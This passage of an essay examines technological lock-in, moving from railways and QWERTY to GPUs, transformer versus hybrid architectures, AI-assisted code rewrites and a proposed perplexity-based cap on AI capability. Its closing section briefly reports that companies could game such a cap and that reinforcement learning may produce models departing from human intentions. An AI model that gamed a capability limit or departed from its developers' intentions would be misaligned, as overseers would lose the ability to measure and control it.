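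That conclusion goes too far, because laboratory players have not spent years learning to use one of the platforms and do not have to persuade thousands of strangers to move with them. Group size matters a great deal. In a 1990 experiment, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil asked each member of a group to pick a number from 1 to 7. Everyone earned $1.30 a round if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1, but anyone who chose 7 earned only $0.10 if even one other person chose 1. In all seven groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest choice fell to 1, although everybody knew that 7 was better for all of them. When the same two people played together repeatedly, 12 of 14 pairs reached 7.

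Small groups can evidently coordinate on the better option, as Farrell and Klemperer suspected, though they doubted that the reasoning would work for many buyers. Real markets have more people than either experiment, but they also have companies that can advertise, offer discounts and sign up partners, as JVC did.

### How lock-ins have ended

Railway companies have often replaced an awkward gauge by converting together. In North America a common standard emerged quickly once long-distance traffic grew, because large companies had absorbed smaller ones and independent lines cooperated. In 1886 the railways of the southern United States moved one rail inwards on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days. Conversion is easiest early. Britain's Great Western Railway kept its broad gauge for more than half a century, until 1892, and India and Australia made substantial progress towards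 a common gauge only after a hundred years. In every case Puffert examined, the gauge that became standard was one of the earliest, so conversion ended the mixture of gauges without introducing a new one.

Governments can coordinate changes that people could not coordinate on their own. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single day in September 1967. The coal wagons disappeared after the state took over both the railways and the collieries, because one owner then bore the costs and received the savings.

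Sometimes the environment changes and the old choice stops working. Puffert cites research by Cowan and Philip Gunby on farmers who relied on chemical pesticides partly because their neighbours did. Spray drifting from nearby fields kills the insects that would otherwise eat the pests, so a farmer can't easily switch alone. In some places this reliance broke down when pests became resistant or new ones arrived. David describes how microwave transmission in the 1950s undermined the rules that had protected AT&T's American telephone monopoly and eventually led to the company's break-up.

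A new generation of products can also make the old contest irrelevant. VHS lost its market to discs, whose makers had learned from the video format war and agreed on a common format before they began selling. Typewriters disappeared too, but QWERTY moved to computers and then to phones because typists carry their skill from one machine to the next. New products therefore end a lock-in only if they replace whatever sustained it. Digitopoly's *Vox gets QWERTY wrong* (2017) observes that typewriter makers and typing schools may explain how QWERTY started, but not why it survives now that both are gone.

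David warns that such exits don't prove lock-in is harmless. Outside shocks arrive irregularly, and people can lose a good deal while they wait for one.

### How strong a claim the record supports

Early events have clearly had lasting effects on technology. Stephenson's background influenced the width of track on half the world's railways, and QWERTY's early association with touch typing still influences how people write. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) conclude that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes lack empirical support in private markets, and add that less is known about other settings. None of the four famous cases contradicts this conclusion if "inferior" means that people could have profited by switching. British coal wagons are the best candidate for an exception, but the law was part of what prevented a switch.

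These cases cannot show how common bad lock-ins are, because nobody chose them at random. Proponents picked the most striking examples, and critics then examined those. This should favour the proponents, so the weakness of QWERTY and VHS as examples of large losses counts against the strong claim. However, economists can easily compare two existing keyboards but cannot compare a reactor with one that nobody developed, so the mistakes that are easiest to document are probably not the largest.

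The lasting losses from an inferior technology will mostly be smaller than the cost of switching, because when the gain from switching is much greater than the cost, somebody usually finds a way to collect it. Switching keyboard layouts takes each person some weeks of practice, and switching a national railway to a different system takes billions of dollars. Large lasting losses are therefore most likely in systems that are expensive to replace and have many owners, none of whom would gain enough from changing their own part alone.

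## Early design choices that may be locked in within AI

AI developers depend on several choices that other people made early on. Most large models run on chips descended from video-game hardware, most language models use a network design called the transformer, and most researchers write their programs in Python. Each of these could be locked in, or could simply be the best option available. Four questions help to tell the difference:

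- What makes the choice pay better as more people use it?
- Did a workable rival exist?
- Did the winner get its lead by accident?
- What would switching cost now?

### Graphics chips

To draw a moving scene, a computer repeats the same small calculation for every point and pixel. The calculations don't depend on each other, so makers of graphics processing units (GPUs) gave their chips many simple arithmetic units that work at the same time. An ordinary processor, or CPU, handles long and varied sequences of instructions well but does far fewer calculations at once.

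Neural networks use a similar kind of arithmetic. A network stores what it has learned as numbers called weights, and each layer performs a matrix multiplication, which multiplies the layer's inputs by a table of weights and adds up the products. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices gives a million results, each the sum of a thousand products, and no result depends on another. The chip also uses each of the two million input numbers a thousand times, so it can spend most of its time calculating instead of fetching numbers from memory.

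*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's main example is the long neglect of neural networks. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights, in 1963 and reinvented it twice. By 1989 they had combined it with networks designed for images. But training a network with many layers overwhelmed CPUs, which have only one channel to memory. In Arthur's terms, the combination still lacked one component, which was suitable hardware.

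Several groups built chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but had too few customers to keep improving them. If a chip costs $50 million to design, a thousand laboratories would each have to pay $50,000 to cover the cost, while five million gamers would each have to pay $10. Sales to gamers therefore funded the GPUs that researchers started using in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

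Companies then designed new chips around neural networks, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which specialise in matrix multiplication. Faster chips make networks that rely on matrix multiplication more attractive, and sales of those networks pay for the next chips. Hooker adds that a chip is worth making only if it will be used for more than three years, so designers aim at networks that already have commercial uses.

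Early GPUs were designed for games and suited neural networks by accident. But by the early 1980s some researchers were already arguing that such networks needed massive parallelism, and they would presumably have used any cheap chip that provided it. The accident probably affected when suitable chips arrived more than what kind of arithmetic they did.

### Ideas that run badly on these chips

If the hardware lottery does lasting harm, some good ideas should be losing out because they run slowly on today's chips. Hooker's example is the capsule network, which was meant to handle rotated objects in images better. It ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs because some of its steps were not matrix multiplications.

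Graph neural networks, which pass information only along chosen links between items, have a similar problem with current hardware. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes them as orders of magnitude slower to train than transformers. A transformer in effect links every item to every other, which wastes some computation but keeps the matrices full and regular, which suits the hardware. With enough data, it can also learn which links matter, so transformers may partly preserve the idea behind graph neural networks.

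A third candidate is text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage in several steps instead of writing it one word at a time. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could cause developers to neglect text diffusion, and so lock in what is "merely expedient". This example is weaker than the other two because most text diffusion models so far use transformers and run on the same chips.

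None of these cases proves that a better idea lost. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise argues that the hardware lottery doesn't mean the transformer lacks scientific merit or that the alternatives were better. The lottery did affect which ideas became cheap enough for researchers to keep working on. Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits communicate in brief pulses like nerve cells, are in much the same position as the nuclear reactors that nobody developed.

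Lock-in to a particular brand of chip is weaker. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) describes training a transformer with 1.2 billion weights on one company's chips and again on Nvidia's A100 GPUs, using identical model code. The two versions differed slightly in how well they predicted text, but the difference did not carry over in the same way to tests of ability. Google also trained its first Gemini models on its own TPUs. Developers can evidently change suppliers without changing the design, as long as the new chip is also good at multiplying matrices.

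### The transformer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a transformer calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens before it and takes a weighted average of their values. This operation is attention:

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Q, K and V are matrices that hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of each key. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. A transformer consists mostly of attention layers alternating with ordinary neural network layers.

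Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 for machine translation, where it soon displaced recurrent networks. A traditional recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries a summary forward, so during training each step must wait for the one before. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the transformer's success on GPUs to its reliance on matrix multiplication, which hides how much data the transformer needs to learn.

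Once GPUs were the standard hardware, the transformer's lead was therefore not due to chance. Its popularity then brought further advantages, such as faster software, tested training recipes and benchmarks on which its scores were widely known.

Its main weakness is the cost of long texts. Comparing each token with every other takes about 64 million scores for 8,000 tokens and a trillion for a million tokens. The newer rivals avoid this with a memory of fixed size. In one of them, the Gated DeltaNet, the memory is a matrix S, which the network updates for each token:

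S_new = α · S_old · (I − 2β · k · kᵀ) + v · kᵀ

Here k is the token's key, scaled to length 1, v is its value, I is the identity matrix, and α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network chooses. The key works like an address. The update multiplies the whole memory S by α, multiplies the entry at address k by a further 1 − 2β, and then adds v there. If β is ½, the old entry disappears. If β is close to 1, the old entry changes sign, which helps the network track something that keeps switching, such as whether a light is on. Transformers have trouble with such tasks, but a fixed-size memory cannot recall every detail of a long text.

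### How the rivals compare

Most developers of the new designs combine both methods. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares such a hybrid with Olmo 3, a transformer from the same institute. Both models have about 7 billion parameters. In the hybrid, Gated DeltaNet layers replace the three in every four attention layers that could see only the latest 4,096 tokens. The hybrid needed 35 per cent fewer training tokens to reach the same error on web text, and 49 per cent fewer to reach the same score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

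The scores at the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, were more mixed:

| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 |
| MMLU Pro (harder exam questions) | 31.2 | 35.7 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 |

After a further stage of training, the hybrid was ahead on code and general questions too. This comparison is less controlled, because Merrill and colleagues also changed the training data and doubled the batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments. On a test of finding information in 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 85.0 and the transformer 70.9, but part of this gap came from using different methods to adapt the two models to long texts. With the same method, the scores were 76.9 and 70.9. On texts of 4,000 tokens, the transformer was slightly better.

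Merrill and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether the benefits of hybrids justify the cost and risk of switching. Several large developers have switched anyway. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines 12 models from four hybrid families, with up to 397 billion parameters. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Open Day* (2026), the model has three layers of Kimi Delta Attention, a fixed-memory method, for every layer of a more standard attention. In his *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (2026), Raschka calls it essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear, an earlier experiment with 48 billion parameters.

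The pure transformer is therefore not locked in under Arthur's definition, at least among developers who can afford to experiment. Switching designs is easier than replacing railway track because developers train each major new model from scratch and can choose a new design each time. Arthur's buyers similarly choose again when their old machines wear out.

Attention has survived, usually in about a quarter of the layers. The fixed-memory layers also succeeded partly because they run well on existing chips. Merrill and colleagues adjusted theirs to match the transformer's training speed on the same hardware. The chip resembles Edison's 110-volt supply and the network design resembles the filament, because developers can change the design freely as long as it still uses arithmetic that the chips do well. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) notes that the fixed-memory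 methods become faster than standard attention only above about 8,000 tokens, so there is less reason to switch for shorter texts.

### Merit and accumulated tuning

A popular design performs well partly because thousands of people have worked on it. A new design that loses a direct comparison may be worse, or may just have had less work done on it.

Olmo Hybrid is good evidence of the hybrid design's merit. It learned more from each token than Olmo 3, a transformer, even though its developers kept the transformer's training settings wherever they could. Any advantage from past tuning should therefore have gone to Olmo 3.

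The programs that run a design on a chip also need tuning. Moonshot AI wrote a new one for Kimi Delta Attention and found that, on an Nvidia H20 chip, it processed input text 1.72 to 2.22 times as fast as the existing program. The design's mathematics did not change, so tests with the earlier program would have underestimated how fast it could run. Moonshot AI also estimates that it now gets about 2.5 times as much capability from each unit of computing power, but it attributes this gain to several improvements, so the figure does not measure the benefit of the attention method alone.

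The transformer's design has also proved hard to improve by small changes. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* reports that most of 20 proposed modifications did not keep their benefits in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The original design may have been very good, or the usual training recipe may suit it so closely that modified versions need their own adjustments to do well. Each model was trained on 23 billion tokens, about 260 times fewer than Olmo Hybrid, so the tests could have missed changes that help only in long training runs.

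### Python and its libraries

One participant in an online discussion about AI research suggested that Python and hand-written reward functions might be locked in, and enough time has passed to check both guesses.

Python is more useful to each new user because earlier users have written libraries for it. A researcher who chooses it gets ready-made tools for building networks, examples to copy and colleagues who can read the code. The participant's alternative was OCaml, which checks data types before a program runs and so catches some mistakes that Python reveals only while running. The discussion also mentioned Swift, which has stricter checks too. Google tried to build a machine learning platform on it but gave up in 2021, and researchers have stayed with Python.

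The loss from staying with Python is probably modest. Python is slow, but it calls libraries written in faster languages to do the heavy arithmetic. As with QWERTY, better alternatives exist for some purposes, but few people would gain enough from switching to make retraining worthwhile. The participant also did not expect Python's lax checks to cause a disaster.

### Hand-written reward functions

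Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, using a reward function to score each attempt. The worry was that researchers would get used to writing rough reward functions by hand, that textbooks and libraries would support this habit, and that safer methods would remain a specialist interest. One such method is reward modelling, in which a second model learns from people's judgments what to reward. The participant called this a weak lock-in and expected researchers to switch if a leading laboratory clearly demonstrated something better.

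That expectation has held up well. Developers of language models widely adopted rewards learned from people's comparisons between answers. But fixed rules have also returned in a new form, because a computer can automatically check whether a program passes its tests. Xu (2026) reports in Sina Finance that Moonshot AI created about 51 million sandboxes, or isolated practice computers, with about 1.5 million different software set-ups while training and evaluating Kimi K3. The company has not published everything about its reward model, so outsiders cannot tell how much the training relied on learned judgments and how much on automatic checks.

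A laboratory with 1.5 million set-ups has a reason to keep using them, which is a form of increasing returns. But each laboratory can change its own reward functions without asking anyone, so the current ones are unlikely to last if a better method appears.

### Rewriting software with AI

Even when one organisation owns all its code, changing the programming language used to be extremely expensive. The Pragmatic Engineer, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, describes the usual course of a rewrite. A team expects it to take nine months. After nine months another six remain, because colleagues have been adding features to the old program, and after those six there is still more to do. If each round takes two-thirds as long as the last, the total is

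9 + 6 + 4 + … = 9/(1 − 2/3) = 27 months

A faster rewrite does more than save wages. If a rewrite takes 11 days, an old program growing at the same rate gets less than 3 per cent bigger in the meantime.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes rewriting Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, in 11 days. He moved 535,496 lines of code from the Zig language to Rust. Zig programmers must release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused steady crashes and leaks in Bun. Rust's compiler, which turns code into a program a computer can run, rejects many of these mistakes.

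Sumner spent about three hours with Anthropic's model Claude working out how each pattern in the old code should look in Rust, and had Claude write this up as a guide. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, two others checked the result for errors, and another corrected them. At the busiest times, about 64 copies worked at once. The first attempt to compile everything produced about 16,000 errors, which Claude also fixed.

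Bun's tests made the rewrite possible. They contain more than a million checks and were written in TypeScript, so they worked on either version. Sumner merged the new code only after every test had passed on all six platforms. The rewrite fixed 128 old bugs and introduced 19 known new ones, which have since been fixed. The new version runs 2 to 5 per cent faster in most of the published comparisons. About 4 per cent of the new code is in sections where Rust's memory checks do not fully apply.

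The computing cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, and says the realistic alternative was not to do it at all. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he has an interest in reporting success, but there is independent evidence that the result works. In July, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used programming tool, which showed that it already ran on the new version.

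GitHub took a more gradual approach with the software that runs its Copilot agent. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer, Stephen Toub, did most of the work with a team behind him, spending about $120,000 on AI and three weeks of his own time. The result was more than 800,000 lines of Rust. The migration took about 14.5 weeks and 128 human-reviewed changes, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). An adapter let the old JavaScript environment and the new Rust parts run together, so GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), Toub writes that a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before agents.

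Neither program was in Python, but developers have moved other programs out of and into Python in the same way. In *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (2026), the Microsoft engineer Bas Brekelmans describes moving an agent service from Python to Rust while customers were using it. *From Translation to Superset* (Wang and Sengupta, 2026) describes the opposite move at JPMorgan, where a language model translated a coding agent from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python. Willison quotes the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto, who concluded from Bun's move that programming languages "used to be LOCK IN, and they're increasingly not so". Hashimoto thought Bun's team could now discard Rust as easily as it had adopted it.

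These examples come from companies with modern code and good tests. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, a blog post on a Microsoft plan to replace a billion lines of C and C++, calls it dangerously naive to think that a few engineers with AI can modernise millions of lines in months. The plan's target was for one engineer to replace a million lines in a month. Sumner's pace was nearly 1.5 million lines a month, so the target is achievable in favourable conditions. The warning still applies to old government and banking systems whose only full description is the program itself. Engineer's Codex similarly notes that an existing program serves as a specification for its replacement, but agents tend to miss its hidden behaviour.

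### What cheap rewriting leaves in place

Rewriting software changes the code behind an interface but usually not the interface itself. After Bun was rewritten, its users typed the same commands and ran the same JavaScript programs, which the tests were meant to ensure. Easy rewriting therefore does little to dislodge JavaScript, because replacing it would still require millions of people to change their programs. Rewriting may even help old interfaces survive, as adapters do, by letting owners fix the problems behind them.

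For the same reason, researchers could leave Python more easily than before but still have little incentive to go first. An agent can translate one laboratory's code in days, but the laboratory would still want to use other people's new libraries, share its own and hire people who can read both. If agents write most of the code and people rarely read it, the laboratory has less reason to stay with Python. The JPMorgan case suggests that each organisation could instead keep its preferred language and have agents translate whatever it wants from elsewhere.

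Chips are harder to change, but the software that supports them should become less of an obstacle. Hooker wrote in 2020 that programs tuned for one kind of chip often ran poorly on another, and that writing even simple programs for reconfigurable chips was painful and slow. Agents that can port half a million lines of code should be able to help with that, although none of the rewrites above involved moving to a different kind of chip.

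Developing the hardware itself is still slow and expensive. Hooker puts the cost of designing a next-generation chip at $30 million to $80 million over two to three years, and the cost of building a factory in 2017 at $7 billion, about 42,000 times the cost of the computing for Bun's rewrite. A new silicon chip for unusual networks needs a design budget and customers but not its own factory, because one factory can make many designs. A company that wants to abandon silicon also needs new manufacturing methods, and Hooker puts the lead time for hardware based on new materials at 10 to 20 years.

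## What can be predicted about the path of AI

Developers can now move a program to another language in days, but some believe they have no real choice about where AI is heading. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that people will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever they decide. The three founded Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy. They compare civilisation to a stream that a barrier can slow but cannot keep from reaching the valley floor. On this view, if a company builds AI to assist workers instead of replacing them, someone else will build the AI that replaces them.

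### Evidence that technologies arrive when their parts do

Barnett and colleagues cite simultaneous inventions as historical evidence. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in America and Paul Héroult in France each found the same way of making aluminium, by passing a current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues also point to similarities between societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, the two societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farms, cities laid out in grids, the number zero, currency and tax officials.

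They give one AI example with dates, GPT-4. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a similar model first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

Simultaneous inventions show that several people could make the same thing, but even among famous inventions only 38 per cent had a second inventor who succeeded or came close, and no list can include inventions that everybody missed. The weakness of the GPT-4 example is that the computing power existed in 2020 only because customers had bought that many chips, so when this prerequisite was ready depended partly on people's choices.

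In *Technocalvinism*, Drago disputes the comparison between civilisations. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the things that separate societies invented, but the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys and not on carts. Some historians blame a lack of suitable animals, but Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows. The toys suggest that Ogburn was wrong to think people had probably invented the wheel only once, but they also show that an invention can exist for centuries without anyone making serious use of it.

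Kevin Kelly makes the same distinction on his blog, The Technium. In a trivial sense nearly every technology is inevitable, because some tinkerer will eventually build a jetpack or a glow-in-the-dark cat. Few of these inventions become common, because they work badly or nobody wants them. Barnett and colleagues need the stronger sense, in which a technology is bound to become common, because an automated worker that exists only as a demonstration doesn't replace anyone.

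### What a delay can change

Barnett and colleagues address two apparent exceptions to their claim, nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that Americans could nearly give up nuclear power because coal, gas and dams do the same job for a similar price. Cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, so one generation's restraint is weak evidence against the claim. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, had no substitute, and many countries built them. American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s as the software spread over the internet.

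Barnett and colleagues therefore end with a narrower claim than the one they began with. They say people will not forgo a technology that offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Drago objects that nobody could refute this, because one can always say afterwards that a technology people did without must have been unimportant. This is a fair criticism of their historical argument, but they make a prediction about AI in advance. They expect full replacement to beat assistance in virtually every job, because assistance still requires a person. They argue that someone with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

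They also grant that people can delay a technology, which weakens their argument more than they acknowledge. Suppose an AI that can break into most computer systems would arrive in 2030, and one that can repair the weaknesses would arrive in 2033. If governments delay only the first by four years, defenders get their AI a year before attackers do, instead of three years after. Both technologies still arrive, but the change in order affects what happens in the years between.

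Drago argues that people can build stronger defensive technologies without first building stronger offensive ones. His main example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete on cost. This weakens the argument about nuclear power, because it shows that people can create a substitute where no good one exists. Whether a technology is irreplaceable therefore depends partly on what people funded earlier.

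### Whether a few people decide

Another reply, from a colleague of the blogger senyakk and discussed in senyakk's *human agency at stake*, is that influence over history follows a power law, so a few people at a few moments account for most of it. Small differences at those moments then send technology down different paths. An obvious example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm.

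Petrov may well have saved industrial civilisation, and even senyakk, who thinks automation is inevitable, accepts that a world cataclysm could prevent it. But Petrov's decision did not affect which technologies people can build if civilisation survives. A person's influence on that depends less on how much they achieved than on whether anyone else was close behind. Kolmogorov's school seems to have taken Soviet mathematics in a direction the Americans did not follow. If Hall had died in 1885, however, it would have made little difference to aluminium.

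AI has some of both. Drago mentions that Meta offered a single researcher a billion dollars, which suggests that a few people greatly influence the pace. But companies bid that much only when several of them want the same work done, and that competition makes it likely that one of them will do it. Drago's other examples also concern timing. Google chose to publish the transformer, donors funded OpenAI when it was a non-profit, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff doubted it would succeed. Different choices could have delayed AI by years, but the reasons for building it would have remained.

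Senyakk concludes that people can still decide who owns automated production and who benefits from it. The essay cites Cornelis Drebbel's submarine of 1620, almost two centuries before anyone used submarines in combat. Drebbel lacked adequate propulsion and life support, so his submarine is also a case of missing components in Arthur's sense.

### Clancy's middle position

In 1989 the biologist Stephen Jay Gould expected that if the history of life were rewound and run again, the result would be radically different. Clancy applies the same thought experiment to technology in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*. He argues that the timing, order and details could have been very different, but that the major paradigms would probably have appeared eventually in some form.

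His case for strong path dependence starts with small natural experiments, like the separation of Soviet and American science, which produce noticeable differences. There are also an enormous number of possible combinations, and people explore them unevenly. A few of the ideas they find get an early lead, often by accident, and then attract most of the further work. Chance therefore affects both which ideas people find and which of those win. Arthur's theory of combinatorial invention covers the first stage, and his theory of lock-in covers the second.

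Clancy then gives reasons why outcomes should vary less than in Gould's account of evolution. Only a small part of the enormous space of possible combinations may be useful. Nature has a limited number of regularities, and people can reach the same one by many paths. Inventors can also look ahead, unlike biological evolution. Growth can even be orderly when there are many possible combinations, as in Jones's model, if better combinations become rarer while people get better at searching.

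The weak point is that nobody has measured the size of the useful part. "Major" is also vague. Electric light was a paradigm and its bamboo filament was a detail, but many things fall between. Machines that do intellectual work look like a paradigm, and the transformer looks like a detail. Whether those machines replace people or work alongside them could be a paradigm or a detail. Barnett and colleagues treat that question as settled by economics, but Clancy's rule does not settle it.

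He began by asking how well governments can steer invention, and he concludes that they probably have a large influence on its direction. He and Mechanize disagree on this, though both expect the big technologies to arrive.

### Why a forecast of failure has to check every route

The writer Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that a technology fails only if every way of making it work fails, so one step that looks too difficult is not enough to predict failure. People who forecast failure usually rely on such a step. A critic of the Wright brothers could have proved that their machine would never fly like a bird without showing that human flight was impossible.

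Suppose a machine needs five parts, and engineers have a 50 per cent chance of making each one by the obvious method. The chance of making all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. If each part instead has three independent methods, each with a 50 per cent chance of working, the chance of making a given part rises to 87.5 per cent, and the chance of making all five rises to 0.875⁵, or about 51 per cent.

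Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, is a recent example in AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A forecaster in 2023 who foresaw this and considered no other route to progress would have predicted stagnation. But the models improved greatly, mostly because of the training that came after pretraining.

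The argument that one blocked step will hold back a technology is valid when a law of physics rules out the goal itself, or when the step has only one workable method. Gwern thinks the second condition holds for breeding human embryos over many generations in a laboratory, which depends on turning stem cells into eggs and sperm. Writing a whole genome from scratch has many possible methods, so he expects it to come first.

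Gwern's rule can also make forecasters too confident. Five routes with a 20 per cent chance each give a 67 per cent chance that at least one works, but only if the chances are independent. If all five need the same scarce chips, they may all fail together. Having many routes can also make a technology likely to arrive while leaving its form hard to predict, because each route still has only a 20 per cent chance.

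### Arrival, timing and form

With Arthur's theory of how technologies originate, a forecaster can list the components a technology still lacks and expect attempts to build it soon after the last one appears, but cannot predict when the last one will appear. With his theory of how technologies are adopted, a forecaster can name the winner only if one rival has a clear advantage or has already locked in.

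The record of forecasts about AI fits this reasonably well. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. A computer did beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, but IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. They also had in mind a program that used rules of thumb to pick out a few promising moves, whereas Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second.

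Forecasts that a technology will catch on probably look more accurate in hindsight than they were, because people forget the technologies that never did. The Convivial Society's *Resistance Is Futile* cites a prediction that living without devices like Google Glass, a pair of computer glasses, would come to seem barbaric. It also quotes the historian Thomas Misa, who warns that people see only the results of past decisions and assume there was no other path.

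Even experts have predicted the timing of AI badly. Drago writes that their estimates of the time left until general AI have shrunk tenfold since 2020. The passing years cannot account for this, since someone who correctly expected a 50-year wait in 2020 would, five years later, expect to wait about 45 more years, not five. Either the earlier estimates were far too long or the later ones are far too short.

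A measurable trend helps predict when a new technology will arrive but is little help in predicting what form it will take. Pretraining scores are the current example. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) expects further transformative abilities once these scores reach a certain range, but he does not know what the abilities will be. He is OpenAI's chief scientist and has seen more of this data than almost anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score (quoted in Mowshowitz).

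Forecasts about the form AI would take have been more accurate where a technology was already locked in. The forecast that researchers would keep using Python was right, as Arthur's model would suggest for a language with so many libraries. A related forecast about hand-written reward functions was less accurate because each laboratory could change its own.

### When influence is cheapest

Arthur advised governments to support a favoured technology at the outset, because after lock-in each sale makes a lead harder to reverse. But people know least about the options at the outset, a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980.

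Early money is better spent on postponing lock-in than on choosing a winner, unless somebody already has good reason to prefer one. Suppose one of two standards is worth 100 more than the other, nobody knows which, and switching later would cost 120. The market has an even chance of settling on the worse one, so the expected loss is 50. A government that picks one now is just as likely to be wrong, so the expected loss is the same. If it instead spends 20 on keeping both in use until a trial shows which is better, the loss falls to 20. Even if the trial is right only four times in five, the expected loss is 40.

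Drago applies the argument about timing to AI that assists people. Workers will pay for tools that keep them employable, but only while they have wages to spend. If AI replaces enough of them first, assistive AI might become too expensive compared with the alternatives, as nuclear power did. He concludes that now is the time to intervene. The mechanism is plausible, since each replaced worker is one fewer customer. But employers also buy such tools, and Drago does not say how many workers would have to be replaced before the market collapsed.

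### A choice still open: how to measure a limit on AI

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their models become. The limits need a yardstick, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens,

L = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

perplexity = e^L

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, and so on. L is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

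Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37 to at least 45 per cent. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 50 per cent on the same assumption. He wants developers to promise not to cross a common limit until they can understand and monitor their models better, for example with a successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning.

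Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It would also work however much of the research AI was doing. Altman and Brockman took up the idea a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

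Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but gave three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 sets out these drawbacks with figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Companies could also adjust their training so that the loss looked worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would push them towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions.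 Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress a cap would miss. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models overall (range 35 to 75 per cent). If the same applied to the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, because companies under a cap would move more effort into later training.

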